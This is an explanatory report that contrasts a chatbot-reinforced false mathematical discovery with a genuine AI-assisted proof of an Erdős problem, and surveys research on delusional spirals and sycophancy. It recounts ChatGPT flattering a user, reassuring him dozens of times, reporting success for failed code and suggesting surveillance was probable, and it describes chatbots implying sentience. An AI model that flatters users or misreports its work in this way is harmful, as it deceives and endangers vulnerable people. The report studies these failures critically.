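# Telling genuine amateur discoveries from false ones reinforced by chatbots

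## Two claims of discovery, one false and one true

Amateurs have always written to experts about their discoveries, and a few have been right. Chatbots have added two new kinds of case. Some people have mistakenly come to believe they have found something revolutionary after long conversations with a chatbot that mostly agreed with them. Since late 2025, a few others have used the same chatbots to settle open problems in mathematics. An outsider who gets an email from one of these people may have trouble telling whether the discovery is real. Scientists, AI companies and the claimants themselves have to work out how to find out, and what to do in the meantime.

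In this report, a discovery claim is a person's assertion that they have found something true, new and important. An amateur is someone who works on a subject without professional training or a research post in it.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) or Claude (Anthropic) runs on a language model, a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train the model on a vast number of books, articles and internet posts, then adjust it, partly by having people rate its answers. To reply, the model takes in the conversation so far, called its context, and continues it. Many chatbots also have a memory that carries details from a user's earlier chats into new ones. Some newer models work through a problem at length in text before they answer, occasionally for more than an hour, but even then the answer can be false.

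### Allan Brooks and chronoarithmics

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, spent about 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT about a new kind of mathematics. He gave the New York Times the whole transcript, which was more than 3,000 pages long. Brooks wrote 90,000 words of it and ChatGPT wrote over a million, according to the Times article, syndicated in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

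Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), a day-by-day reconstruction in the magazine Toronto Life, traces the start to 6 May, when Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT about the number. He remarked that mathematics looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Brooks then wondered whether numbers might change over time and acquire new properties. Within 36 messages, ChatGPT was writing lines such as "You've just pierced the veil." ChatGPT also came up with the name chronoarithmics.

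Brooks had not finished high school, and he was suspicious. Around midnight on the first day he asked whether he sounded delusional. "Not even remotely crazy," came the answer, along with a list of people without degrees who had changed the world, Leonardo da Vinci among them. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. (Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, right or wrong, sycophancy.)

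Brooks also wanted proof. ChatGPT guided him through running code he could not read, first on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the items that give the most value within a weight limit, and then on cryptography. According to DT Next, the first programs were real attempts but made little headway, and ChatGPT then simply reported success. Brooks now believed he could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. On 15 May he began warning the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptographers across North America, using messages ChatGPT had drafted.

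Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof. ChatGPT attributed the silence to the seriousness of the findings, and on 17 May it told Brooks that surveillance by at least one security agency was "now probable". He was sleeping badly, skipping meals and watching for strangers at his son's school. Meanwhile, the theory's claimed applications grew to include a levitation machine, a force-field vest and conversations with animals.

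The Times asked Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, whether any of it had merit. Tao said a new way of thinking could in principle solve such cryptographic puzzles, but he found neither the formulas nor the programs convincing. He saw precise technical terms mixed with informal uses of the same words, which he called a red flag. He also said that language models will often "just cheat" when asked for code to verify a result.

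A second chatbot, Gemini, ended the episode, but only on Brooks's second attempt. Milton reports that Brooks first described his theory to Gemini in leading terms, and Gemini replied that, if the theory were viable, his would be a mind "almost unprecedented in human history". On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked, as a neutral hypothetical, how likely such a framework was to be wrong if someone had built it with ChatGPT. Gemini put the chance of a real discovery at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks then spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's messages into the other until ChatGPT conceded that the work was fake.

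The Times attributes Gemini's better answer to its context: Gemini received the whole story in one message, without weeks of enthusiastic conversation beforehand. An experiment by the newspaper suggests that Gemini was not a more honest product than ChatGPT. The reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the middle of Brooks's conversation and had each model write the next reply. Both carried on much as ChatGPT had.

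Mental illness does not clearly explain what happened either. Brooks had no history of it. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use mattered. The therapist who treated him from July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks has since sued OpenAI.

### Liam Price and Erdős problem 1196

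The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left behind more than 1,000 problems, which vary enormously in difficulty and importance. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps them on a public website where each problem has its own page, status and comment thread.

Liam Price, 23, had been working through the list with ChatGPT as a hobby. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Price lives in southwest England, has no formal training in mathematics and has not attended university. His occasional collaborator, Kevin Barreto, was a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. The pair had begun in late 2025 by giving randomly chosen problems to the free version of ChatGPT.

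Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets: sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive; {3, 6, 10} is not, because 3 divides 6. Erdős scored such a set by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) over its members *a*. In 1966 he and two colleagues, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi, conjectured that if every member of a primitive set *A* is at least *x*, then

$$\sum_{a \in A} \frac{1}{a \log a} \le 1 + o(1),$$

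where *o*(1) stands for an error that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. The best earlier bound, by Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, was about 1.399. Lichtman had tried to bring it down to 1 and got stuck.

Price knew none of this history. On Monday 13 April 2026 he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, a model available to paying ChatGPT users. In his prompt, preserved in pr337h4m's discussion thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, he told the model not to search the internet, described the exercise as a test of creative proof-writing, and asked for a full "proof or disproof". The model ran for 80 minutes and 17 seconds. "It came up with what looked like a right solution," Price told Scientific American, which first profiled him, in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. He sent the solution to Barreto, who saw that it was unusual and alerted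 experts.

The argument was right, and its method surprised them. People who had worked on the problem had all begun with the same standard moves, and Tao said they "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaned-up version of the argument, the core of which is short.

The proof uses a random process that starts with a number *n* and repeatedly divides it by a factor *q*, chosen with probability Λ(*q*)/log *n*, where *n* is the current number. The function Λ (the von Mangoldt function) equals log *p* when *q* is a power of a prime *p*, and zero otherwise. Its values over all the factors of *n* add up to log *n*, so the probabilities add up to 1. From 12, for instance, the process goes to 4 with probability log 3/log 12, about 0.44, and to 6 or to 3 with probability about 0.28 each. This produces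 a chain of numbers, each dividing the one before. A primitive set can share at most one number with any such chain, since of any two numbers in the chain one divides the other. If the process instead runs upwards from 1, the chance that the chain passes through a large number *n* is very nearly 1/(*n* log *n*). Adding these chances over a primitive set of large numbers gives the chance that the chain meets the set at all. That chance cannot exceed 1, so the sum of 1/(*n* log *n*) over the set is at most 1, up to the small error, as the conjecture states.

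ChatGPT's own text was much less clear. Lichtman called it "quite poor" and said an expert had to sift through it to see what it meant. He and Tao then shortened the proof. People checked the proof publicly in the comments on Bloom's website. By early May, eight authors, including Price and Barreto, had released a paper that used the method to prove several more conjectures.

One worry that Tao raised in that thread, preserved in Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, was survivor bias. People were throwing thousands of runs at Erdős problems and reporting little besides the successes, so one good proof might be a lucky throw. Tao asked for repeat runs, with a commitment to report failures as well. The group Arb Research supplied ten, with instructions not to search the internet, and eight of them ended in a claimed proof. So this success was probably not a fluke, at least for this model on this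 problem. (It also complicates the question of how much credit belongs to Price.)

### How the proof became accepted

Their paper was a preprint, a manuscript that its authors post online before any journal has accepted it. In peer review, a journal's editors ask specialists to judge whether a manuscript is correct, new and worth publishing. That can take a long time, and Castelvecchi reports that mathematics referees were already overburdened before AI-written papers began to arrive. A preprint has not been through peer review, so its existence is weak evidence that its contents are right.

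The proof of Problem 1196 could be checked faster with Lean, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Lean's checker as a small trusted kernel that accepts or rejects each step mechanically. Barreto used software from the start-up Math, Inc. to translate the proof into Lean, and the proof passed. The mathematician Yates points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that this is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

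In his blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (What's new, 2026), Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, by which he means working out how it fits with what mathematicians already know. In this case, AI tools made generating and verifying the proof very quick, but digesting it still took weeks of expert attention.

### What separated them

Neither Brooks nor Price had credentials. Each relied on a chatbot for mathematics he could not have produced himself, and each ended up with a claim that experts would ordinarily doubt. Price thought his proof looked right, but he did not know that it was.

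Neither the use of a chatbot nor the size of a claim is a good way to tell a false discovery from a true one. By late 2026 AI had helped to settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers dating from 1859. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude, and volunteers certified the Lean proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

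The problems themselves are a better way to tell the two cases apart. Price's problem was posed by someone else as a statement that was definitely true or false, and experts already agreed on what would count as solving it. Chronoarithmics was not built on such a statement. The claim that "numbers can change over time" cannot be proved or refuted until someone says what it means, and whenever one application failed to convince, ChatGPT could supply another. Price also had a finished argument that a specialist could read through and, if it was wrong, find the faulty line, while Brooks had programs he could not interpret and a transcript longer than several novels.

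Brooks did seek outside checks. He told friends from the start and wrote to experts nine days in. But his friends could not assess the mathematics, and the experts got dramatic warnings that contained nothing they could quickly test. When the experts did not reply, ChatGPT was left to interpret their silence. Price had a collaborator who could recognise a promising proof, and a website where specialists were already reading about the same problem. The difference between the two men is therefore partly in whom they could reach.

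These two cases are unusually clear, and the contrasts between them can't serve as a test. Many wrong proofs also address a precise problem and proceed neatly to a conclusion. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong.

### Weighing a claim

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such a track record with the evidence for a particular claim. In its odds form it reads:

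posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before considering the new evidence. A sensible starting point is the base rate, the share of claims of that kind that turn out to be true. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the odds one should give the claim after considering that evidence.

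Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 unsolicited proofs of famous conjectures is correct, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. The author of one such proof reports that the chatbot that helped write it has confirmed it. If the chatbot confirms 99% of correct proofs and 90% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and the odds barely change, to about 1 to 908. Now suppose instead that Lean has accepted the proof and an expert has checked the formal statement. If half of correct proofs pass both checks (the rest being too hard to translate into Lean) and one wrong proof in 100,000 does too, the likelihood ratio is 50,000, and the odds become about 50 to 1 in favour.

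Asking the same chatbot again does not supply the missing evidence. Brooks's 50 reassurances came from one long conversation, in which earlier praise formed part of the context for later praise, so they were not independent. If they had been, 50 likelihood ratios of 1.1 would multiply to about 117 and raise the chance of a correct proof to roughly one in ten. Once it is clear that a chatbot will say yes whether or not the proof is correct, another yes has a likelihood ratio of 1. Brooks needed an independent check, a test whose result does not depend on the user's wishes or on the chatbot that helped make the claim.

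Anyone responding to a discovery claim can endorse a wrong one (false validation) or reject or ignore a correct one (wrongful dismissal). ChatGPT falsely validated Brooks's claim for three weeks, which harmed his health, his job and his standing with the professionals he had contacted. If the experts had stopped reading when they saw Price's background, a correct proof, and a method that went on to settle other conjectures, might have sat unread on a website. It is easy to avoid one of these errors completely by committing the other. For example, a mathematician who deletes every unsolicited proof will never endorse a bad one, but would also have deleted Price's.

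## What a chatbot-reinforced false discovery is

A chatbot-reinforced false discovery, such as Brooks's chronoarithmics, is a discovery claim that meets three conditions:

- The claim is false, or too vague to be true or false.
- The person who makes it is highly confident that it is right.
- That confidence would collapse without the chatbot's agreement.

Parts of chronoarithmics were false, such as the claim to break encryption, and parts were too vague to be wrong.

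People usually arrive at such a belief through a delusional spiral, a conversation in which a user grows more and more confident in a false belief as the chatbot affirms it. Many spirals don't involve a discovery. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes James, a man in upstate New York who came to believe that ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer setup to free it from OpenAI.

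### Dependence on the chatbot

It is hard to check whether someone's confidence would collapse without the chatbot's agreement, because the conversation without it never took place. The best evidence is usually how the person reacts when something interrupts the agreement. Brooks told NPR that he started to lose his certainty when nobody answered his warnings, and he gave up the theory soon after Gemini disagreed with it.

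James lost his belief when he read the New York Times article about Brooks, even though ChatGPT had not changed its answers. A few paragraphs in, he realised that the same thing had happened to him. The article gave him another explanation for ChatGPT's agreement, so he could no longer treat it as evidence.

Some statistical evidence also suggests that chatbots influence these beliefs rather than just echo them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted two models to the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. Both models predicted whether the next message would endorse a delusion. One allowed the user and the chatbot to influence each other, and the other removed the chatbot's influence on the user. The two-way model fitted far better. In that model, a user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded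 quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it exceeded the user's effect on the chatbot.

A chatbot's messages help to predict what the user will write next, but that doesn't show that the chatbots caused the delusions. Something outside the chat, such as several nights without sleep, could be influencing both the user's messages and the chatbot's. An experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour would be better evidence, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical, since it would mean encouraging delusions in some participants.

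### Error, eccentricity and delusion

Someone who makes an honest error can be just as confident as Brooks was, but their confidence comes from an argument they have tried to follow. If Price's proof had been wrong, it would have been an honest error, because he thought it looked right and sent it to someone who could check it. A person who trusts one faulty chatbot calculation, then drops the result when a colleague finds the fault, has also made an honest error.

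Lone theorists had private theories of physics or evolution long before chatbots existed. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a relative of its author who believes that evolution as usually understood cannot work, and has patched it with ideas from quantum mechanics. He calls the result noctogenesis. After apparently leaving it alone for years, he has gone back to it with a chatbot's help. The author writes that he would have blamed the chatbot for the theory if he had known the man less well. But the theory came first, and the chatbot only made it easier to research and write about. Taking the chatbot away would probably slow the writing and leave the belief intact, so noctogenesis is not a chatbot-reinforced false discovery, even if it is false. An outsider needs to know something about the person's history to tell such a theory from a chatbot-reinforced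 one, and an email to a physicist rarely includes that history.

The contrast with clinical delusion is less clear. The American diagnostic manual DSM-5, as quoted in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Brooks's belief does not fit that definition well. He kept asking for evidence against it, ChatGPT kept giving him bad answers, and he changed his mind when he got a better one.

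A person can have both a psychiatric illness and a false discovery that a chatbot reinforced. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and developed severe mania over eight weeks. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from the tariffs that the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them before entering a psychiatric ward. He recovered gradually after leaving hospital, and seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Mania can sustain grandiose beliefs on its own, so it is unclear whether he would have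 lost confidence in his method if ChatGPT had disagreed. A psychiatric diagnosis therefore doesn't settle whether a case fits the definition.

A closer clinical parallel may be folie à deux, which *In Search Of AI Psychosis* also discusses. In this rare condition, a psychotic person passes on a delusion to someone who lives with them and seldom talks to anyone else. Separating the two usually cures the second person. The analogy is imperfect because a chatbot has no illness to pass on. The post suggests that the user most likely introduces the odd idea, the chatbot returns it in a slightly stronger form, and the two go back and forth until the idea seems certain.

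Role-play and open speculation do not meet the definition because it requires confidence in the claim. Someone who uses a chatbot to invent the physics of a fictional universe is not claiming anything about the real one, and someone who wonders whether numbers could change over time has not yet claimed that they do. But either can turn into belief. Brooks started with a casual question about pi. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

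### Hard cases

Suppose Price had asked ChatGPT 50 times whether his proof was right, and had become certain because it always answered yes. His certainty would have been no better founded than Brooks's, but the proof would still have been correct, so it would not be a false discovery. Nobody can therefore call a claim a chatbot-reinforced false discovery with confidence before someone has checked it. Until then, an outsider can at most work out that the person's confidence depends on a chatbot. That is a reason to give the confidence little weight as evidence, but it does not show that the claim is false.

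Rediscoveries are easier to handle. An amateur might notice that 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, prove that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², and hear from a chatbot that this is a breakthrough. The theorem is true and the proof may be correct, but mathematicians have known the result since antiquity. A claim of discovery includes a claim of novelty, and only that part is false here. A literature search would correct the mistake without invalidating the proof.

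A false theory can also contain a useful idea. Suppose someone's theory of levitation comes with a program that solves certain scheduling problems faster than existing programs. The definition applies to one claim at a time, so the levitation claim can be a chatbot-reinforced false discovery while the claim about the program is true. Someone could test the program without reading the theory, and its success would not be evidence for levitation.

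Professionals can be misled too. *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a post on the mathematician Peter Woit's blog, gives the example of a paper by the physicist Steve Hsu, which Physics Letters B published. Hsu announced that the paper was based on original work by GPT-5, an OpenAI model. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim examined it and, according to Woit, eventually realised that it was nonsense. Oppenheim warned of papers that get through peer review "because they look technically correct". The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who had not read the paper in detail, commented under the post that "nonsense" was somewhat harsh and not what Oppenheim had meant. A later commenter said the word was accurate because the paper set out to show one thing but used criteria for showing another.

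Even if the critics are right, this case fits the definition poorly. Hsu, a physicist, can follow the calculations, and a journal had accepted his paper, so his confidence probably did not rest mainly on GPT-5's agreement. The case looks more like an honest error that began with a model's suggestion. In one way that is more worrying than Brooks's case, because the usual expert check apparently missed the error.

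### What the chat logs contain

The most detailed evidence about delusional spirals comes from the study that Moore and colleagues published in March 2026. They analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some had answered a survey advertised online. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helped found, or through journalists, whose reporting had corroborated events in the logs. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusion.

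The team first read the logs and drafted 53 codes, or labels for what a message might contain, which they later cut to 28. One code marks messages in which the user demonstrates delusional thinking, and another marks messages in which the chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the team used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, based on the message and the three before it. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

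To check the model's labels, the researchers had people rate 560 of the messages, 20 for each code, with three raters per message. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement between the model and the majority of human raters was moderate, at .566. Agreement among the human raters was only slightly higher, at .613 on a related measure. The model mostly erred by applying too many labels. The human majority agreed with 183 of the 299 labels the model applied in this sample, and the model missed only 8 labels that the majority applied.

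Nine of the 19 logs contained what the authors call novel pseudoscientific theories. One user believed they had invented a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared the user to Einstein. Another relied on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Sometimes the chatbot supplied the theory. When one user asked for mind-blowing insights into philosophy, mind and reality, the chatbot came up with a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user then helped to develop.

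Probably not all nine should count as chatbot-reinforced false discoveries. Several of these people also believed that they had supernatural powers or that the chatbot was conscious, and we cannot tell from the logs what they would have believed if the chatbot had disagreed with them. However, on average, 29.4% of the chatbot messages a participant received endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.5% of the messages the participant sent.

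The finding most relevant to discovery claims is that 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. This category covers claims of historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, such as "You birthed the age of conscious emergence." The figure is again an average across participants, so the one person who contributed nearly a third of all the messages does not dominate it.

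The percentage is much less certain than it looks, because this code was one of the least reliable in the study. The model applied it to 13 of the 20 messages checked, and the human majority agreed with only four of those 13. Kappa was .237 between the model and the majority, and .167 among the human raters, who evidently had trouble deciding what counts as grand. If the model overcounted at the same rate in all the messages, the true figure would be closer to 12%, although 13 messages are too few to correct it properly. Such messages were probably common, but the study does not establish that they made up more than a third of the total.

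Moore and colleagues also found that conversations tended to continue longer after these messages. For each code, they used a regression to predict the number of remaining messages from whether the current message matched the code, controlling for its position in the conversation. Romantic interest had the strongest association, with the rest of the conversation more than twice as long, on average, after a message that expressed it. Grand significance was among the seven codes with the largest associations.

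Flattery may well keep people talking, but the regression doesn't establish this because it compares messages from different conversations and different users. A user with very long chats and an unusually grandiose chatbot would help produce this result even if no compliment ever prolonged a conversation. Long conversations could also make chatbots more grandiose.

The study has no comparison group. All the participants had reported harm, and the researchers did not apply the same codes to the logs of people who had used chatbots heavily without trouble. This matters most for the sycophancy figures. The paper's introduction gives the share of chatbot messages with markers of sycophancy as more than 80%, but its results section gives more than 70%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The lower figure is safer to use. Both figures include messages that simply encourage the user or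 restate what they wrote, which chatbots also do when helping someone write a cover letter. The study cannot show how far 70% is above normal. The researchers warn that their codes describe what happened to these 19 people and cannot separate delusional logs from ordinary ones.

Most of the evidence also comes from an older model, GPT-4o, which accounted for 81% of the chats where the researchers could identify the model. OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that GPT-4o had become excessively sycophantic after an update. About 12% of the chats were with GPT-5, and these still showed both sycophancy and delusions. *DelusionEval* (2026), a later evaluation by some of the same researchers, used transcripts from 18 users to test newer chatbots and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways characteristic of delusional spirals. So the problem has outlasted GPT-4o, though the rates in the original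 study may not apply to current models.

### How common these cases are

Nobody knows how many people have held a chatbot-reinforced false discovery. The available figures either count people who came forward or measure something broader.

The Human Line Project has collected the largest known set of cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), which mainly presents a mathematical model of the process, reports that the group had documented almost 300 cases and mentions at least 14 deaths linked to serious ones. NPR put the group's membership at around 200 in August 2026, including friends and relatives of the people affected.

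We can learn little about typical users from these numbers, because the project sought out people in trouble. Etienne Brisson, one of its founders, told NPR that in his first week he messaged about 25 people who had posted on Reddit about such experiences. Around ten replied, and their stories included six deaths or hospitalisations.

Discovery seems to be a minority theme even among reported cases. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the project between August 2025 and February 2026, about half of them from friends and relatives. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions, of which 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious and only 16 (15.7%) involved a scientific or pseudoscientific discovery. Moore and colleagues found a much higher share, nine in 19, perhaps because full transcripts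 contain much that short survey answers leave out. Morrin and colleagues say that their self-selected and unverified reports cannot show how common such harm is, or that chatbots caused it.

The most quoted figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. But *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that the estimate does not distinguish psychosis from delusions associated with AI. It also includes people who were already ill and turned to ChatGPT for unrelated reasons, and it could easily miss a calm person who is sure they have unified physics.

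Anthropic's data have a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and found a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality in about one in 1,300 (0.076%). Some of these conversations validated grandiose identities, but the category also covers beliefs about persecution and much else. The rate is also per conversation rather than per person, and one person in a spiral can have hundreds of conversations.

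The number found in hospital records is much smaller. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use, 17 of them in a first psychotic episode. They counted only patients who had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and whose clinician had mentioned AI in the notes, so Brooks, whose therapist did not think he was psychotic, would not have been included.

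The estimate that best fits people with chatbot-reinforced false discoveries is also the roughest. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* asked 4,156 blog readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, and they reported 77 cases. It assumed that each reader had about 150 close contacts and estimated about one case per 10,000 people a year. The same method gave nearly correct results for the share of people who have an identical twin and the share who are named Michael. Of the 60 cases with usable descriptions, 16 involved people with no known risk factors who had become "somewhat crackpottish" but otherwise remained mostly normal.

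Scaling his estimate down to those 16 cases gives about one person in 40,000 a year. Those cases still include both people with new mathematical theories and people who became very interested in crystals, and they leave out anyone whose friends did not notice. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

All of these methods probably miss people who still believe in their discovery, since they have no reason to report that a chatbot harmed them. The methods probably also miss people who quietly dropped their discovery after a weekend, because they have little to report.

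## How a chatbot's agreement turns into a user's certainty

Brooks was suspicious of ChatGPT's praise on the first night, kept asking for reality checks, and became certain anyway. To explain a case like his, we need to know why the chatbot kept agreeing and how its agreement could convince someone who was trying to be careful.

### Why chatbots agree

A chatbot's tendency to agree with users comes largely from how developers adjust the model after its first training on text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict how much people would like an answer and score it accordingly. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. If raters favour answers that agree with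 the user, those answers score higher, and the chatbot ends up agreeing more.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 comparisons of answers that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and used a regression to find which features predicted the raters' choices. Raters favoured truthful answers, but they also favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, and such a match was consistently among the best predictors. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

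The same researchers compiled 266 misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between a helpful correction and a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their errors. They had no internet access and sometimes couldn't tell which answer was right. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. An original theory of mathematics would probably be even harder for a rater to judge.

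More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They used an automated grader to separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three sets of human ratings. In the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in public votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

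A weak preference can still have a large effect, because training can amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of the training, in which the probability of each possible answer *y* changes according to its score *r*(*y*):

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The number β measures how strongly the training favours high-scoring responses. In an invented example, a model endorses a user's false claim 30% of the time before this training, and endorsements score half a point higher than corrections. Training raises the endorsement rate to 41% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 4. If corrections scored higher, the same training would reduce sycophancy.

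The effect also depends on how often the model endorsed the false claim at first. A model that did so only 1% of the time would still do so only 7% of the time at β = 4. So this mechanism does the most damage where the model has no firm knowledge, as is likely with a newly invented theory.

Developers also use language models as judges in place of human raters, and this can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", though nobody had asked for that. The team then trained a small model on the instructions for 20 values. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions rewarded the opposite of each value. The team picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to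 produce sycophancy, so the experiment shows that model-written instructions can make a model more sycophantic but doesn't measure how much they contribute to sycophancy in commercial chatbots.

Users' ratings may have contributed to the behaviour of GPT-4o, the model that Brooks and many others were using. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) recounts OpenAI's explanation for the update that the company withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contribute as well.

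### A model of the spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* gives a mathematical account of what this agreement can do to a user. Its running example is a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe, but the model works just as well for a discovery claim. Suppose that a user has a theory that is in fact wrong, and starts out thinking it equally likely to be right or wrong. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

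1. The user voices an opinion about the theory. Someone who gives it a 70% chance of being right speaks in favour of it 70% of the time and voices doubt the other 30%.
2. The bot privately draws *k* facts that bear on the theory. In the simulations, *k* is 2.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π it chooses the report that will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to make the report up. Otherwise it picks one of the facts at random and reports it truthfully.
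4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot always picks at random.

The bot has no aim of promoting the theory. If the user voices doubt, a sycophantic reply supports the doubt.

Each fact is weak evidence. It favours the theory with probability 3/5 if the theory is right and 2/5 if it is wrong. A favourable report therefore has a likelihood ratio of (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and an unfavourable one has a ratio of 2/3, which exactly cancels it. A user who starts at even odds and has received *n* more favourable reports than unfavourable ones will give the theory odds of

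$$1.5^{n} : 1$$

One favourable report raises the user's confidence from 50% to 60%. With five more favourable reports than unfavourable ones, it reaches 88%, and with 12 more, the odds are 130 to 1, or just over 99%. Each report is only weak evidence, and the user makes no mistake in the arithmetic.

With an honest bot, the user would be unlikely to get that far. Since the theory is wrong, 60% of the facts count against it, and the chance that favourable reports would ever outnumber unfavourable ones by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, even if the conversation never ended.

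The user's mistake is to count every favourable report as a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is right only for a bot that picks its facts at random. If the bot would say yes whether or not the discovery is real, as with Brooks's 50 reassurances, each yes has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds. Counting each of those 50 as 1.5 would give odds of more than 600 million to 1.

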